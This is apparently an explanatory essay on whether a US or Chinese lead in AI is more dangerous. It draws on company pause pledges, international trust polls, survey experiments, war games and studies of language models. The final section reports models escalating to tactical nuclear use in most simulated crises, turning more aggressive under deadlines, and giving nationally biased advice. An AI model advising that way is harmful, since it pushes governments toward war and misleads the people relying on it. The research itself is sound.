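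Even if Shih is right, his argument favors China only on the risk of accidents. A Chinese lead might then mean a lower risk of losing control of AI but a higher risk of deliberate misuse.

### American calls to slow down

American companies have talked about slowing down far more than Chinese companies have, though they first weakened their promises to do so. The safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make stopping conditional on what their competitors do. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Tegmark complains that companies are "sprinting toward a cliff".

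By July Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had nevertheless endorsed the idea of a coordinated slowdown or pause. According to the index, they required several well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company promised to go first, and nobody specified what would start or end a pause. Each company can therefore support a pause without expecting to carry one out. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development.

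Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, but neither the American nor the Chinese government did. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Beijing's reaction counts against the view that China is eager to slow down. But Beijing had some reason to be suspicious, because the Americans proposing restraint were ahead and Amodei also wanted to keep chips from China.

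In November Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies write rules to suit themselves. At the end of the month Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Congress has passed neither proposal.

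OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed training voluntarily. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to 刘. These decisions are better evidence of caution than any of the proposals, because each company risked falling behind the other. The delays also do little to shrink the American lead over China. Two months is less than a quarter of a nine-month lead, and if Chinese developers rely on the outputs of American models to improve their own, an American delay slows them too.

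Nothing requires either company to stay cautious. Each can end its pause at any time, and outsiders cannot check what it did during the pause.

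## What surveys, experiments and war games show

When outsiders cannot check what a country's leaders and developers are doing, they have to rely partly on its reputation. Polls can measure that reputation but not how dangerous the country is, since a government can be popular while planning a war or unpopular merely because of its tariffs. Reputation still matters, because promises of restraint only work if other governments believe them, and elected governments find it hard to depend on a country their voters distrust.

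### Whom people trust to regulate AI

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". In the median country, 53 percent had some or a lot of trust in the EU, 37 percent in the United States and 27 percent in China. The survey did not ask about Russia. The table shows some of the national results.

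| Country | Treaty ally of the US | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| France | Yes | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Germany | Yes | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Japan | Yes | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| South Korea | Yes | 53% | 58% | 21% |
| Turkey | Yes | 36% | 23% | 32% |
| India | No | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | No | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Nigeria | No | 72% | 79% | 79% |
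| South Africa | No | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| Mexico | No | 35% | 24% | 38% |

The survey included 15 US treaty allies in NATO, Asia and the Pacific. Trust in the United States was on average 12 points higher than trust in China in those countries, but in 13 of them fewer than half of people trusted the United States. In the nine other foreign countries, the United States led by an average of 6 points, but without India and Israel, China led by about 4 points.

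Many of these answers probably express a general opinion of each country. In Turkey, 57 percent of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those who disliked it. In Kenya, 49 percent had heard nothing at all about AI, yet Pew Research Center found that 62 percent trusted the United States to regulate it and 61 percent trusted China. The question also concerns regulation, not war, so someone could trust China to regulate chatbots and still fear its army.

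Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent.

A newer poll by the London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whose AI models they trusted. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people trusted models from their own country most. Among foreign models, they preferred Japan's, with America's just behind. China's models drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

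In 11 of the 15 countries, more people thought China led in AI than thought the United States did. The Next Web calls these clear majorities, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives a figure of at least 40 percent for Canada, Britain and France, so the share in some countries may have been less than half. American models actually lead, which is a reason not to treat public opinion about AI as expert judgement.

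### Which country people like and which they fear

Opinion of the United States has fallen sharply since the 2025 survey. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries and territories. China was viewed more positively in 25 of them and the United States in six, according to WRVO (2026). The six include India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, which all have reasons to worry about a stronger China nearby.

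In Canada, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 57 percent in 2023 to 33 percent in 2026, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 14 to 44 percent. Across 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 percent said the United States interfered in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45 percent for China. This fits the historical record of interventions, but many people may have been thinking of the attack on Iran by the United States and Israel, since most or all of the interviews in every country took place after it. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) found signs that opinion worsened in some countries as the war went on.

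The Democracy Perception Index, a survey for a Danish foundation founded by a former NATO secretary general, shows a similar pattern. It scores each country by subtracting negative opinions from positive ones. In 2026 the United States scored −16, Russia −11 and China +7 (Aris, 2026, *Global democracy perception of US collapses*). The American score had been +22 two years earlier. Europeans still rated Russia lowest, at −47, compared with −35 for the United States and −14 for China.

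Russia's higher worldwide score shows that a country's reputation can differ greatly from the danger it poses. Russia was in the fifth year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and few people outside its neighbourhood had much to fear from its army.

News reports disagree about which country people in this survey named as the biggest threat to the world. Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026) puts the United States behind Russia and Israel. Geopolitical Economy Report's *Major study shows world sees USA as biggest threat, and prefers China* says the United States came first in 65 of 84 countries. The second account fits better with a comment by the head of the polling firm about a growing perception of the United States as the world's biggest threat. But Geopolitical Economy Report is strongly critical of American policy, and its figures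 imply a sample of only about 285 people per country, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points for each country.

Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Consider the U.S. an Important Ally* (2025) reports an earlier survey that asked respondents which country posed the greatest threat to their own. At least three-quarters of Poles and Swedes named Russia, about half of Australians and Japanese named China, and 68 percent of Mexicans named the United States. Most people seem to fear a strong country near their own. If superintelligence let a state coerce distant countries as easily as its neighbours, these answers would be a poor guide to which countries people should fear.

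Many people who named the United States as their greatest threat were also worried about the economy. About three-quarters of the Canadians who named it said it endangered Canada's economy a great deal, while 53 percent said the same of Canada's national security.

For AI, the most important finding may be how quickly allies have lost trust in American promises. Wike and colleagues found that 83 percent of Canadians considered the United States a reliable partner in 2022, but only 35 percent did in 2026. A Canadian government that joined the coalition Amodei proposes would have to trust presidents who have not been elected yet. None of these polls surveyed Chinese or Russian leaders, who most need reassurance that the United States would not dominate them.

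### Whether Americans are readier to kill civilians

Survey experiments can test what people would approve of, which bears more directly on danger than reputation does. Researchers give different groups versions of a story that differ in one detail, so a difference between the groups' answers shows the effect of that detail.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, told Americans about an imaginary war that Iran had started. In the scenario, as described by War on the Rocks, more than 10,000 American soldiers had already died, and a ground invasion to end the war would probably kill 20,000 more. The president could instead bomb an Iranian city. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) explains that the scenario resembles Truman's choice in 1945.

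When a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 56 percent of Americans surveyed preferred it to the invasion. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 67 percent of a separate group preferred the strike when told that ordinary bombs would kill the same number. Dislike of nuclear weapons therefore changed about one answer in nine. In another version, the nuclear strike would kill 2 million people, or 100 civilians for every American soldier it saved, and 60 percent of Americans said they would approve (Stanford News, 2017).

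The wording may have encouraged some of this support. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the experiment and found that most Americans still thought it wrong to target civilians. Support for the bombing fell when the researchers asked people to think about law or ethics first. A president who wanted to bomb a city would be unlikely to begin by raising those concerns, but opponents in Congress and the press might raise them.

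Americans do not stand out from people in other democracies in their willingness to use nuclear weapons or kill civilians. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports an experiment with people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to do both, the French and Americans were about equally willing, and the British were the least willing. In every country, a majority or nearly a majority would support a nuclear strike if it worked better than conventional weapons, but support fell as civilian deaths rose.

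This is good evidence against the idea that American voters are uniquely ruthless. It does not show whether they are more or less ruthless than the Chinese or Russian public, and researchers running a similar survey in those countries would have to account for people's fear of answering honestly. The results also suggest that public opinion would be a weak check on any of these four governments once a war had begun.

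A decisive lead in AI would change the choice in these experiments, because a country with robotic soldiers would not have to weigh the lives of 20,000 of its own people against those in a foreign city. The public would then have less reason to approve of destroying the city. The scenarios also begin with an attack by the other side, so they cannot show whether Americans would support using such a lead against a country that had done nothing to them.

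### The same act by different countries

People might judge an act more leniently when a country they like commits it. In the most useful test, researchers would describe the same use of AI to everyone, such as disabling a rival's computer networks, but tell some people that the United States did it and others that China or Russia did. The closest well-known experiments are about other acts.

For *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Jessica Weeks and Michael Tomz asked Americans and Britons about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some people read that the country was a democracy, and others read that it was not. Support for attacking its nuclear sites was about 11 percentage points lower among Americans and 13 points lower among Britons when the country was a democracy. People felt less threatened by a democracy's weapons and thought it more wrong to attack a democracy.

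This is a double standard because the same act provoked different responses. Whether it is unfair depends on whether democracies really are less dangerous. A Briton who trusts American superintelligence more than Chinese superintelligence might also be assuming that they are. That assumption would be sensible if Britain's experience of democracies were a good guide, but it would mislead an Iranian.

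Foreign criticism of the United States can also change Americans' opinions. Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin studied "whataboutism", in which a government answers American criticism by pointing to American misdeeds. In their 2024 experiments, such replies reduced Americans' support for their government's position, especially when the American misdeed was recent and similar to the conduct being criticized. Which country gave the reply made little difference. Even a Chinese complaint about American uses of AI might therefore influence American voters if it were accurate and they heard it.

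The Democracy Perception Index contains a similar hint. In 85 of the 98 countries surveyed, more people sided with Denmark and Greenland than with the United States, and Americans did too, by 12 points. But most Americans stood to gain little from taking Greenland, so this is weak evidence that they would object to a use of AI that made them richer or safer.

### War games with human players

Presidents and generals, who make these decisions, may not think like the public. For *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War games in which American officials and experts acted out crises. He found that the players were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons, partly because they expected escalation and feared for their country's reputation. That contrasts with the public's answers about Iran, although the players often faced an enemy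 that could strike back.

Few published games have combined the United States, China and advanced AI. The table describes three.

| Game | Players | Main result | Could it compare countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues at RAND, 2020 | Experts playing the US, China and three other countries, in one game | Fast autonomous weapons caused escalation nobody intended | No, because there was only one game |
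| Lamparth and colleagues, 2024 | 214 national security experts in teams | Teams chose varied responses to a crisis over Taiwan | No, because every team advised the US |
| Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024 | Players in 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* | Races were destabilising, and good outcomes depended on cooperation | Not reliably, because organisers did not run it as an experiment |

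To show resolve, players in the RAND game also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines. That could be dangerous in a real crisis, because a government that let its weapons fire without approval to frighten an enemy would have less control over what happened next. A single game shows that this can happen, but not how often.

*Intelligence Rising* comes closer to the subject of superintelligence. Players run governments and AI companies over several imaginary years, and decide what to build, what to steal and what to agree on. They often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. This account comes from the people who ran the sessions. The game's rules also partly determined the results, since players who race will tend to meet disaster if its designers assume that racing is dangerous.

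None of these games can show whether Chinese leaders would use a decisive lead differently from American ones, because an American who plays Xi Jinping acts out what Americans expect of Xi. In a better experiment, researchers would recruit former officials from both countries, give each country's team the same lead over a rival that could not retaliate, and record whether the team attacked.

Comparing American and Chinese players in a war game would require many teams. If American teams attacked in 40 percent of games and Chinese teams in 20 percent, researchers would need about 80 games for each country to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Even then, the players would know that nobody could die and that the game would end that day, whereas a real leader might hold the advantage for years.

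### Language models as leaders

Researchers can run far more games if language models make the decisions. In a 2024 paper, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each play eight invented countries. All five models tended to escalate, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons. Those models are now very old, but the results from newer ones have not been reassuring.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and published the results in February 2026. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was cautious when a game had no fixed end, but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. The countries were imaginary, so the games compare models rather than nations. A government that expected its lead in AI to last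 nine months would also face a deadline, but Payne's result is only weak evidence that human leaders would respond as GPT-5.2 did.

In some tests, the models' advice changes with the country named. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). The models often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. This might reflect America's frequent interventions, or the large amount of English writing that urges American presidents to act. It cannot be a forecast of what the governments would do, since Russia has hardly been more restrained than Britain.

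Models also show national bias. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale gave four models the same statements attributed to different authors. All four agreed with a statement less when told that a Chinese person had written it, and the effect was especially strong in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Models can also be bad at playing people unlike themselves. Lamparth and colleagues also ran their Taiwan crisis game with language models in place of the experts. The models made many of the same broad choices as the experts, but their choices did not change significantly when the players were described as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Such a simulation is unlikely to capture the difference between Xi and an American president.

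These simulations are more useful as tests of AI advisers. American forces and Chinese military researchers already use language models. If a model gives more warlike advice about the same crisis when its user is American, or when a deadline is close, it could make a government more dangerous even if that government's leaders and laws stay the same.
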